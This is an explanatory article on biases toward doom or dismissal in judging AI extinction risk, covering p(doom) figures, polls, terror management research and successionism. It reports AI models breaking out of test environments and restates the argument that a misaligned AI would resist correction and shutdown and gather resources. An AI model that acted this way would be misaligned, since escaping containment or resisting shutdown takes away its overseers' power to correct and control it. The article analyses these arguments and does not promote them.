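# Biases toward doom and toward dismissal in judging AI risk, and the mistake of inferring a conclusion from the other side's errors

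## What do "doom" and "dismissal" mean, and what counts as a bias or a fallacy?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, executives and critics have argued for years over how likely such a catastrophe is, and much of the argument is about the people on each side. Those who expect a catastrophe say that their opponents cannot face it or cannot imagine it, while those who find the idea absurd say that the believers have revived an old story about the end of the world or are selling something.

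"Doom" here means the belief that an AI catastrophe is likely, whether or not that belief is justified. "Dismissal" means setting the risk aside as not worth weighing, so someone who has weighed the risk and found it small has not dismissed it. People in the field often give their view as a number called p(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, usually by a stated date.

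Writers on both sides use the vocabulary loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found critics moving from lethal weapons to structural violence under one heading, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" for extinction. Philosophers commonly use it more broadly, to include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, so a probability estimated for one sense does not apply to the other.

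### The case for the risk and the case against it

The best-known argument for AI risk concerns systems that pursue the wrong goals, and Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it in five steps. First, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Second, a system will probably try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve whatever final goal it has. Third, AI that can improve AI may pass human intelligence quickly. Fourth, when people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it will resist, because a shutdown would defeat its goal. Fifth, a system far more capable than its makers would succeed in resisting them. AI could also lead to catastrophe without going rogue, by helping a small group of people build a biological or chemical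 weapon.

The main objection to this story is that it relies on a series of steps nobody has observed and gives the machine motives it need not have. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim "very unlikely and speculative" and does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a similar argument in January 2025, saying that an AI must have wants before it can want to kill everyone, and that he did not find it clear that AI has any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his earlier arguments among those that everybody thinks of at first and that have standard replies.

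### September 2026

Until the late summer of 2026, the argument over AI risk was mostly among specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Then, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at the two companies, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

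The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

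Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that none of this was new to people in the field. Prominent figures had given similar numbers for years, but much of the public took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

### How far apart the estimates are

The table below lists some of those numbers, with the outcome and date for each. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) collects several of them to attack the practice. The last row comes from *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), which describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters.

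| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | above 0% | human extinction | no date given | Shendruk |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Nolan |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | no date given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date given | Axios |
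| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | human extinction | no date given | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% | human extinction | no date given | Shendruk |
| AI forecasters | below 0.5%; below 5% | AI kills a billion or so people | 2030; 2050 | Harford |

At the low end, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his figure below 0.01% in 2024. Yudkowsky's 95% is more than nine thousand times as high. In surveys, AI researchers typically give answers around 5%.

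The columns for outcome and date matter as much as the percentages, because even a small slip in either changes what the number means. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, but his words, as quoted by Axios, cover any very bad result. She also changes Hubinger's timeframe from a decade to "by 2030", which shortens it by about six years. Coxon, not Hubinger, wrote of the end of the decade.

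Definitions can also hide a disagreement, and the AI forecasters and Hubinger are further apart than a quick look at the table suggests. The forecasters' figure is for about a billion deaths. Extinction would involve at least that many, so their probability of extinction can be no higher than that figure and must be below 5% even by 2050. Hubinger's probability of extinction is above 10% by about 2036.

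### A probability, a policy and a mood

A probability is a claim about the world that events can support or count against. A policy preference is a view about what people should do, and a mood is how someone feels about what might happen. People arguing about AI risk often confuse the three, and opinion polls make them easy to confuse.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys based on random samples, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In that poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll,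 2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Those two "concerned" groups make up the 73% that headlines reported. Roser describes the figure as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is partly fair, but the question measures concern rather than how likely people think the risk is. A person who puts the probability at 1% could truthfully answer "very concerned", given what is at stake, and a fatalist who puts it at 50% could answer "not so concerned". The figure also doesn't show which danger people had in mind. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

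Poll results also differed on policy. Quinnipiac found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But only 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it. In the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast".

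Concern about AI also shifts along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so something besides that progress has probably shaped the answers of at least one of them.

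Choosing a policy takes more than a probability of doom, because the choice also depends on the stakes and on what would work. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. By that reasoning, someone with a low p(doom) can support a great deal of safety work. People who share a high estimate can also disagree about what to do. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger and stayed at Anthropic, while Coxon left and urged others to consider doing the same.

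### Weighing the risk and setting it aside

Gowers pictures the debate as layers, with the objections that first come to mind at the bottom, the usual replies above them, then the answers to those replies, and so on. Someone who relies on a bottom-layer objection without knowing that replies exist has dismissed the risk, whatever probability they give it. A low estimate is reasoned if the person knows the replies and has answers to them. A high estimate is reasoned if the person can say which steps of the argument it depends on most and what would lower it, whereas someone who says 90% because a famous researcher said so is reporting whom they trust.

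Enrico Fermi gave a clear example of dismissal when Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could power a nuclear weapon. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. The AI forecasters in the table, by contrast, reach their low numbers by estimating the chances of disasters of increasing size, from one that kills a thousand people or costs a billion pounds to one that kills a tenth of the world's population. Harford notes that people can observe and learn from the smaller disasters.

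Some critics decline to give any number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has data on AI-caused extinction. If she is right, her objection applies to LeCun's 0.01% as much as to Yudkowsky's 95%, and it leaves the size of the risk open. Hinton partly agrees with her. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says he thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Even if he is right, that doesn't tell us how likely the catastrophe is.

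### Valid arguments, sound arguments and fallacies

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A fallacy is a flaw in reasoning that leaves the conclusion without the support it seems to have. Many fallacies are common enough to have names.

Suppose a woman finds the bakery closed and concludes that the baker is ill, because the bakery closes whenever the baker is ill. Her argument is invalid because the bakery could be closed for other reasons, and today is Monday, when it is always closed. But the baker does have the flu, so her conclusion is true even though her argument does not support it. Anyone who noticed her error and inferred from it that the baker was well would commit the fallacy fallacy, which is to conclude that a claim is false because an argument for it is fallacious.

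An argument can also be valid but unsound. Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of one popular objection, the Distraction Argument. It says that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment and more influence over policy for technology executives; that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today; and that it therefore distracts from them. The conclusion follows, but they dispute the premises. They see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, which they think the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and they note that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Even a sound version would show only that such talk has a drawback for attention and policy, which doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe.

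### Biases, motives and interests

A cognitive bias is a person's systematic tendency to err in one direction when judging or deciding, whereas a fallacy is an error in an argument, and either can occur without the other. Many biases come from heuristics, which are quick methods of thought that usually give good approximate answers. The availability heuristic, for instance, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" is easier to recall than "park". Similarly, participants in a 1978 study judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many.

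Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what people want to be true, or by what they want to be seen to believe. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether the evidence allows them to accept a conclusion they welcome, but whether it compels them to accept one they don't. Gowers admits to something close to this, saying he avoided thinking about extinction from AI partly because he feared what he would then owe his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson.

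Plain self-interest means having something to gain when other people believe a claim, and it can change what people say without changing what they think. A salesman who praises a product he privately doubts is not reasoning badly. Coxon answered the charge of self-interest in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) by saying that he had quit two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That greatly weakens the suspicion that he was promoting the company's stock, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning, since people also give up money for beliefs they reached through bad reasoning.

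The early catalogue of biases about risks on this scale dates from 2008, when Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, went through availability and then these:

- hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look predictable once one knows it
- the neglect of "black swans", events both very rare and very large
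- the conjunction fallacy, or rating a detailed story as likelier than one part of it
- confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits, with motivated reasoning as its emotional form
- anchoring, the pull of whatever number one saw last
- the affect heuristic, by which one good or bad feeling settles both the risks and the benefits of a technology
- scope neglect: people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000
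- overconfidence
- bystander apathy, the tendency to wait for someone else to react first

Yudkowsky wanted every committee on a possible disaster to include someone who knew this research, ideally the same person who knew the physics or the biology. He was not trying to show that any particular catastrophe was likely. When he asks why so few people act on existential risks, he gives only reasons why people would neglect them, which suits the position he now holds near the top of the table. But he also applied the list to himself. He had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and by 2008 he called that statement "complete gibberish". He also asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?", and told readers to refute an opponent's factual claims before diagnosing the opponent.

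The evidence in Yudkowsky's chapter comes from studies involving birds, word-counting, student theses and political arguments. He said that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet, so applying any of these findings to human extinction was an extrapolation.

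## Does the wish to cope with death push people toward doom or toward dismissal?

People on both sides of the AI argument use the fear of death to explain their opponents' views, though Yudkowsky's list of biases leaves it out. Some say that extinction is too frightening to think about, so people judge it unlikely. Others say that those who expect superintelligence are hoping for a cure for aging, or that they predict everyone's death because they dread their own. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) treats AI as one of the monsters through which a culture expresses its fears, and similarly suggests that stories of an AI apocalypse may signify a fear about mortality. That may be right, but the stories could express this fear whether or not the danger is real.

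Claims like these usually draw on terror management theory, which psychologists have tested in hundreds of experiments. The credibility of these claims depends on whether the theory is right about how people cope with death and whether the effects it describes extend to beliefs about AI.

### Terror management theory

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people build cultures and religions partly to escape the fear of death. In 1986 the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned his idea into a testable theory. As the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* describes it, the theory starts from the disposition to stay alive that people share with other animals. But people can also think about the future, so they know that they will die and that they cannot predict when.

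That knowledge could cause crippling terror. According to the theory, people control the terror with a cultural worldview, a shared account of what the world is like and how to behave in it. They gain self-esteem by living up to its standards, and close relationships protect them too. A worldview also offers ways to outlast death. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* distinguishes literal immortality, such as heaven or reincarnation, from symbolic immortality, such as having a park named after one's family.

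If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them defend it harder. Psychologists call this the mortality salience hypothesis. *Not so terrifying after all?* lists defenses such as supporting one's own group, punishing outsiders and bolstering self-esteem.

The hypothesis implies that frightened people will hold more tightly to the worldview they already have, but not whether they will believe in an AI catastrophe. Explaining doom or dismissal by the fear of death therefore requires a further claim about which belief is comforting.

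### Do reminders of death change what people believe?

In a typical experiment, half the participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die and afterward. *Dying the right-way?* gives the exact wording of these two questions, which are standard in the field. The other participants answer matching questions about another topic, such as dental pain or watching television. Everyone then does an unrelated task because, according to the theory, the effect appears only after people stop consciously thinking about death, as *Reminders of Mortality* explains. Finally, the experimenters measure how strongly people defend their worldview. In a well-known 1994 study, Greenberg and his colleagues had Americans judge the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. Participants who had written about death favored the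 pro-American writer more strongly than the others did.

For years the evidence looked strong. Brian Burke and two colleagues pooled 277 such experiments in 2010 and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and the response, which is a large effect for social psychology.

Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff then chose the 1994 study for Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiment. They wanted a finding that would probably replicate, because they were testing whether involving the original researchers helps. They recruited 21 American labs and more than 2,200 participants. Half of the labs, chosen at random, designed their own version without expert advice, and the rest followed a procedure that several of the original authors had helped shape. Neither group of labs found the effect. The methodologist Lakens (2022) reports that the published analysis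 covered 1,550 people at 17 labs and put the effect at 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. He thinks it deserves to be a "poster child" for findings that do not replicate.

Defenders of the theory had two replies. First, the labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original authors had said they would not run the study at that time. Second, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out that the project's plan had called for at least 40 people in each condition at each lab. They found a significant effect when they kept only the labs that met this target.

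To see how much such choices matter, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reran the analysis under all 45 combinations of the proposed exclusion rules. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence that it is present. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect. The defenders' result therefore depends on a particular way of choosing the data, though Klein and colleagues say that their failure to find the effect does not prove it unreal.

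The older literature is prone to publication bias, since researchers tend to publish the experiments that work. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, using several methods to correct for this bias, and got conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, that most were too small to detect them reliably (the average group had about 28 people), and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half of Burke's figure.

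Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) gives a harsher reading of the same data. It estimates that 11% of all the studies researchers ran, including those they never reported, would have given a significant result, with an interval from 5% to 21%. Chance alone would produce 5% if no effect existed, so the analysis cannot rule out that every significant result was a false positive, but it also cannot show that most of them were.

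These effects are on different scales, so the last column converts each one to the chance that a random person from the group that wrote about death defends their worldview more strongly than a random person from the other group. If the reminder does nothing, that chance is 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Source | Data | Effect | How often the person reminded of death scores higher |
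|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues, 2010 | 277 experiments | correlation of 0.35 | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, size to assume | 643–825 studies | correlation of 0.18 | 60% |
| Klein and colleagues, Many Labs 4 | 1,550 people | 0.07 standard deviations | 52% |

One part of the theory has held up better. For the *Registered Replication Report*, 22 labs in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The reminders worked best with no delay before the measurement, which fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on a delay. But any explanation of AI beliefs based on the theory also needs the next step, from thinking about death to defending a worldview, and that step is doubtful. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failed replication, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

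Even with a correlation of 0.18, the reminder would account for only about 3% of the variation in people's responses. Published estimates of AI risk range from below 0.01% to above 95%, and such a weak influence could explain very little of that spread. A lifelong fear of death might have a stronger effect than a few minutes of writing about death, but these experiments test only the writing.

### Denial

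The fear of death could most simply affect beliefs about AI through denial, with people concluding that extinction won't happen because it is unbearable to think about. Terror management theory implies that extinction should be worse than an ordinary death because it also ends symbolic immortality. Nobody would be left to remember the dead or read their books. Only people who expect their souls to outlast the world would still have the comfort of immortality.

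Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) ran five studies, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, and found that firm believers in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than others did. Levesque (2016), in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting*, describes how the team tried to rule out other explanations. Believers were no more likely than others to accept an unrelated scientific article, so the difference was not just due to greater trust in science. It also remained when the article put the end 50 to 200 years away, too late to kill the participants' families. Believers resisted the doomsday article more when they first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality.

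This is the best evidence that people reject predictions of extinction because such predictions threaten them, but it isn't strong. None of the studies was about AI, and the last four had 81, 80, 144 and 74 participants. Believers may also find the end of the world easier to accept because their religion teaches them to expect it, rather than because it comforts them. The questionnaire result avoids that problem by comparing believers with other believers, but it relies on the same sort of brief prompt that failed in Many Labs 4 with far more people.

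If the result carries over, secular people should be the most reluctant to believe in extinction from AI. Yudkowsky, an outspoken atheist, puts the probability above 95%. One person can't refute a claim about averages, but the theory doesn't obviously explain his view.

Other evidence suggests that the fear of death pushes people in different directions. When psychologists reminded people of death and then asked about the apocalypse foretold in religious prophecy, strong fundamentalists believed in it more, and less fundamentalist people believed in it less. That fits the idea that people cling to what they already think, not the idea that fear generally produces denial.

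People can also deny their anxiety while accepting the danger. A researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, say that she isn't worried, and keep busy so as not to think about it. Her estimate would look the same as that of someone who really was calm. This kind of denial affects what people do about the risk more than their estimate of it, and it makes the charge of denial hard to test. If worry counts as fear of extinction and calm counts as suppressed fear, nothing a person says could count against the diagnosis. A fair test would need a sign of denial other than disagreement, such as refusing to read the arguments or reading only the reassuring ones.

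### Salvation

Some people hope that superintelligence will cure aging or let them live on as software. In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared this hope with those of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagined in their books what Geraci called a "fantastic paradise in which robotics and AI improve mankind and the world". They promised a world of intelligent machines and minds freed from biological bodies, much as the apocalyptic writers had promised a new world and purified bodies to live in it.

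In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison from hope to fear. Thelot finds six stages in most stories of the end times, each with an AI version: a corrupt present (flawed human bodies and minds), a prophecy (technologists foretelling superintelligence), a time of trials (people losing their jobs), a threat to humanity's survival (a misaligned system), a rescue (researchers solving the alignment problem) and a utopia (people living forever in digital form). Thelot concludes that the warnings about AI matter less to policymakers than to anyone curious about old, repressed fears.

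The resemblance is real, but it can't support that conclusion. Thelot's version combines the optimists' paradise with the pessimists' catastrophe, though the two groups disagree. Yudkowsky's forecast stops at extinction, with no utopia afterward and no faithful few who survive. Religious prophecy can comfort believers because it promises that some of them will be saved. A forecast in which everyone dies for good offers no such comfort, so the wish for salvation is a poor explanation of why anyone would believe it.

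Many secular warnings would also fit most of the six stages. Szilard, who told Fermi that a chain reaction could power a bomb, lived in a troubled world, foretold a terrible weapon and hoped that wise action would avert the worst. He was right about the weapon. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end of the world was approaching. That record is a good reason to distrust people who claim to have found the date in scripture, but most of the predictions are religious and rest on quite different grounds from an argument about machines. And if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it as a success. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies the inference that a belief is false because of where it came from, by arguing that machines larger than humans must be impossible because our ancestors had reason to fear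 large people.

The wish for AI to save us from death would better explain why people expect AI soon than why they expect doom. Someone with this wish needs AI to arrive while he is still alive, which gives him a motive to expect it soon. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 using a collection of past predictions about when AI would match humans. If the wish had shaped the predictions, the dates should have clustered near the end of each predictor's life expectancy, but they did not. Many predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the predictor's age, so something other than the hope of rescue probably shaped them.

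A wish for rescue from death could still raise p(doom) indirectly. A person might expect superintelligence soon because he longs for it, and later stop trusting it to be kind but keep the early date. He might then think doom more likely, because short timelines leave less time to make AI safe. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### A shared end

Dying while everyone else lives on can seem worse than dying along with the rest of the world. If so, people who dread their own death might find some relief in believing that everyone will die soon. They might also find relief in thinking that a doomed world excuses them from their duties.

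Terror management theory suggests the opposite, because a shared end would destroy everything that might outlast the individual. *Apocalypse Now* (2025) tested the effects of thinking about extinction. Participants watched an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, and some were also reminded of their own death. Death-related thoughts came most readily to those who had both the apocalyptic video and the reminder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared end is soothing. The same people also defended their worldview less, perhaps because they saw little point in defending a culture that wasn't going to last.

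If the thought of a shared end makes one's own death easier to bear, we might expect old people to be especially drawn to it, since they are closest to dying. But UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that in a survey of 1,409 Americans led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, belief in the end of the world generally declined with age. It held steady or rose only among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. The survey compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew older, so the pattern may reflect when they were born. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that people take comfort in a shared end, except perhaps in religions that promise something good after it.

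### AI as humanity's children

Parents often think of children as a way of living on, and some people think of machines the same way. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be no great loss if it did. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes Moravec, who was less alarmed than others because he considered future machines "our progeny". Kulveit also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who compares AI systems to children whom we guide until they "grow into their own beings". On a Vox podcast, the writer Sigal Samuel traces successionism to religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

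Kulveit wants to explain why successionism spreads whether or not it is true. He argues that most people who build advanced AI know the basic case that it is dangerous and also want to see themselves as good. In his account, this creates a painful tension, along with dread of extinction, sadness at becoming obsolete, the wish to be on the winning side and a long habit of trusting progress. Ideas that relieve the tension will spread. Some play down the danger ("the risk is not that high"), and others justify the work ("it's better if the good guys develop AGI", meaning AI that can do whatever humans can). Successionism removes the tension by accepting that humans may be replaced and calling it a good outcome.

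The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than measurements, and the fear of death is only one of the tensions he lists. Successionist ideas are also older than the present pressure on AI developers, since Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988. Kulveit could answer that cultures mostly recombine old ideas, so an old idea may spread now because it has become useful. His account predicts, testably, that successionist views should be more common among people socially close to AGI development, where the tension should be strongest, than among similar people elsewhere. Even if a survey confirmed that, those people might just have heard the arguments for successionism more often. A true belief that relieved the tension would also spread the same way as a false one. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately.

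Successionism can also lower a person's p(doom) without changing what they expect to happen. Two people may agree that AI will probably replace humanity, but the one who sees the machines as heirs may not count that as a catastrophe. Someone comparing their p(doom) figures could then mistake a difference in values for a disagreement about danger.

AI can offer a more modest kind of survival as well. For *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) built a website where people draft instructions for an AI agent that would act for them after they die. The site only simulates the agents. One participant wanted the agent to keep improving their photographs forever. Another, from a Chinese tradition of venerating ancestors, wanted it to bless the grandchildren each year and receive offerings from them in cryptocurrency. Hu and Long report only four early observations, from people they had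 invited to imagine such an agent, so these can't show how common the wish is. But an agent can bless grandchildren only if they are alive, so someone with this hope has a reason to want humanity to survive, and so perhaps to believe that it will, whereas a successionist's hope doesn't require any humans to survive.

### What surveys have measured

No published experiment or survey appears to have measured both fear of death and p(doom) in the same people. The closest research concerns religion, which is a rough stand-in for belief in an afterlife, and general attitudes to AI.

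*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious saw AI as more of a threat. Belief in heaven gives some protection from the fear of death, so a simple version of terror management theory predicts the opposite. But the surveys were not designed to test that. They examined moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to playing God as explanations. Someone can find AI threatening for all of those reasons and still think it will never kill anybody.

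Billet's survey is more relevant to beliefs about catastrophe. About a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) explains that each participant then read about one of five kinds of risk, and that unregulated AI was included under technological risk. Only about 280 people would therefore have answered about technology. Across the survey, people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme preventive measures. Religious people thought the end was nearer than nonreligious people did.

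These results suggest that a person's general picture of how the world ends affects how they judge a particular danger. But the survey was observational, so it can't show that the picture caused the judgments. The results also don't show that the picture came from a fear of death. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed existential anxiety about AI among the Saudi public. Their survey was about how AI makes people feel, so it doesn't show whether a fear they already had affects what they believe about AI.

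### The same fear behind opposite beliefs

Three engineers might be equally afraid of dying and still disagree about AI. One can't bear the thought that AI might kill his children, so he decides the danger is science fiction. Another expects AI to cure aging within twenty years. The third has a serious illness and finds it easier to believe that everyone else will soon die too. Fear of death seems to explain all three beliefs, and it would explain them just as well if the engineers swapped them. Learning that one of them fears death therefore gives us no reason to think his estimate of the risk is too high or too low.

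Another weakness of the theory is that it applies to everyone. If all people fear death, that fear alone cannot explain why they differ, just as the oxygen in the air cannot explain why one house burned down and the one next door did not. Some other factor, whether religion, friends or knowledge of the arguments, must separate the optimist from the pessimist, and that factor then explains most of the difference between them.

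A better test would measure how much people fear death, ask for their p(doom), then give everyone the same mix of reassuring and alarming evidence and see how far each person's estimate moved. If fear causes denial, the most fearful people should discount the alarming evidence more than others do, and if fear pushes people toward doom, they should discount the reassuring evidence more. The mortality salience hypothesis implies that fearful optimists and fearful pessimists would both resist evidence that contradicts their views, so the fear of death would make both sides more stubborn without moving the average estimate.

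## Does the difficulty of imagining large change lead people to dismiss AI risk?

People may dismiss AI risk because they can't picture a world with machines far more capable than humans, which would be unlike anything they have lived through. Fear of death might also make them reject a danger they do understand. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described both reactions when he asked whether machines can think.

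Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. Few people say this so openly, he wrote, but it affects most of those who think about the question. He expected the objection to be strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not try to refute it, but thought that people who felt this way needed consolation and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

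Turing had a separate explanation for why some people were sure that a machine could never learn from experience or do something really new. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow job, and concluded that every machine must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing was writing about whether machines could think, not whether they would harm anyone. He noticed other people's errors, but his own forecast was still inaccurate. In 1950, he expected that in about fifty years a computer could chat so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. No program could do that in 2000.

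### Preferring the present and expecting it to last

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. In their experiments, people choosing among investments picked an option more often when the question described it as the one they already had.

That finding is about what people want, and it doesn't obviously lead them to dismiss AI risk. Someone who likes the world as it is has a reason to dread a technology that could transform it. If this bias shapes opinions about AI, it may partly explain why more Americans view AI negatively than positively in polls.

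Dismissal would come from a different form of the bias, in which people expect the present to continue more than the evidence warrants. An accountant might assume that she will do the same job in 2040 because she has done it since 2010. Such assumptions are usually sensible, because most things change slowly. They show a bias only if the people who make them are wrong more often than they should be, which we can find out only by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

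### Floods and experience

People also judge how bad things can get by the worst they have seen. Yudkowsky reports that people refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price far below a fair one. According to a 1962 study by Robert Kates, people living on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience" and treat the floods they remember as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so a large flood does enough extra damage to raise the average yearly loss.

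Someone who has only seen AI make small, fixable mistakes could likewise take the worst mistake so far as a guide to the worst that AI could do, even though the mistakes stayed small partly because the systems could not yet do much. Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The nearest case may be the Toba eruption around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed.

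Insurers have records of past large floods, so they can show that the homeowner's estimate is too low, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. The flood studies therefore suggest how people would misjudge the danger from AI if it were real, but we can't use them to determine whether it is.

### Ten doublings

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After one year it is 4, and after five years it is 1,024. Someone who sees the first year's gain of 3 and expects the same gain every year would predict 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 after five years. Her straight line matches the true figure at the end of the first year, but by the end of the fifth the true figure is 64 times as high as she predicted.

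This error is called exponential growth bias, and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the classic experiment, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and guessed its level five years later. The experimenters' answer was 25,000. In some versions 90% of people guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Showing people the numbers as a curve didn't improve their guesses.

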